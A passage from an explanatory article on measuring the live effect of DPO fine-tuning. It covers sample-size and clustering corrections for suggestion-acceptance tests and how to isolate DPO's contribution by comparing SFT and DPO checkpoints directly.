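where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The factor 7.85 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Here the result is 7.85 × (0.2100 + 0.2139) / 0.0001, or about 33,300 suggestions. Detecting half a point would take four times as many.

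If each developer sees 200 suggestions during the test, 33,300 seems to require only 167 developers per group. But the formula assumes that every decision is independent, and acceptance depends heavily on the developer. The standard correction multiplies n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of suggestions per developer and ρ is the correlation between one developer's decisions. With m at 200 and an assumed ρ of 0.05, the factor is 10.95. The team then needs about 365,000 suggestions, or 1,800 developers, in each group. Running the test for twice as long hardly helps, since it lowers the requirement only to about 1,750 developers. Comparing each developer with their own acceptance rate before the test would help more, because past behaviour predicts so much of the variation.

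Rare signals make the problem worse. At Meta's rate, a million chatbot answers would receive about 1,000 hearts. A 10% rise would add 100, which is only about twice the standard error.

### Finding out what DPO contributed

Most published live results compare a new system with an old one. Shape Your Feed changed the buttons, the choice of posts and the ranking as well as the model. Mellum's live acceptance rates compare models of very different sizes, and Airbnb's figures cover a whole new way of taking notes. These results can justify releasing the product, but another team can't use them to decide whether DPO is worth adding.

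Han and colleagues' live test shows how to isolate the effect of one part of the reward, although it used reinforcement learning. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 70B chatbot with different reward weights on predicted hearts. Compared with a weight of zero, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 by 28%. Nothing else differed between the versions, so the change in weight must have caused the rise.

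The equivalent for DPO is to serve the SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint trained from it side by side. Both need the same system prompt, retrieved documents, filters and sampling settings, and the team should assign users to them at random. The test of the mental-health chatbot Ash came close to this design and found no benefit. A third group could receive the SFT checkpoint after further SFT on only the chosen answers. If that version does as well as the DPO version, training on the rejected answers added no benefit. The team should also record response times, since a DPO model that writes longer answers will keep users waiting.

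Testing each checkpoint separately against the old product is a poor substitute for comparing the checkpoints directly. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), human assessors preferred a model trained with SFT and DPO to the untuned baseline in 45.8% of comparisons and preferred the baseline in 12.7%, a highly significant difference. The SFT model without DPO had a slightly higher win rate against the same baseline, which would suggest that DPO did harm. When the assessors compared the two tuned models directly, they preferred the DPO version more often, though the difference was statistically inconclusive.
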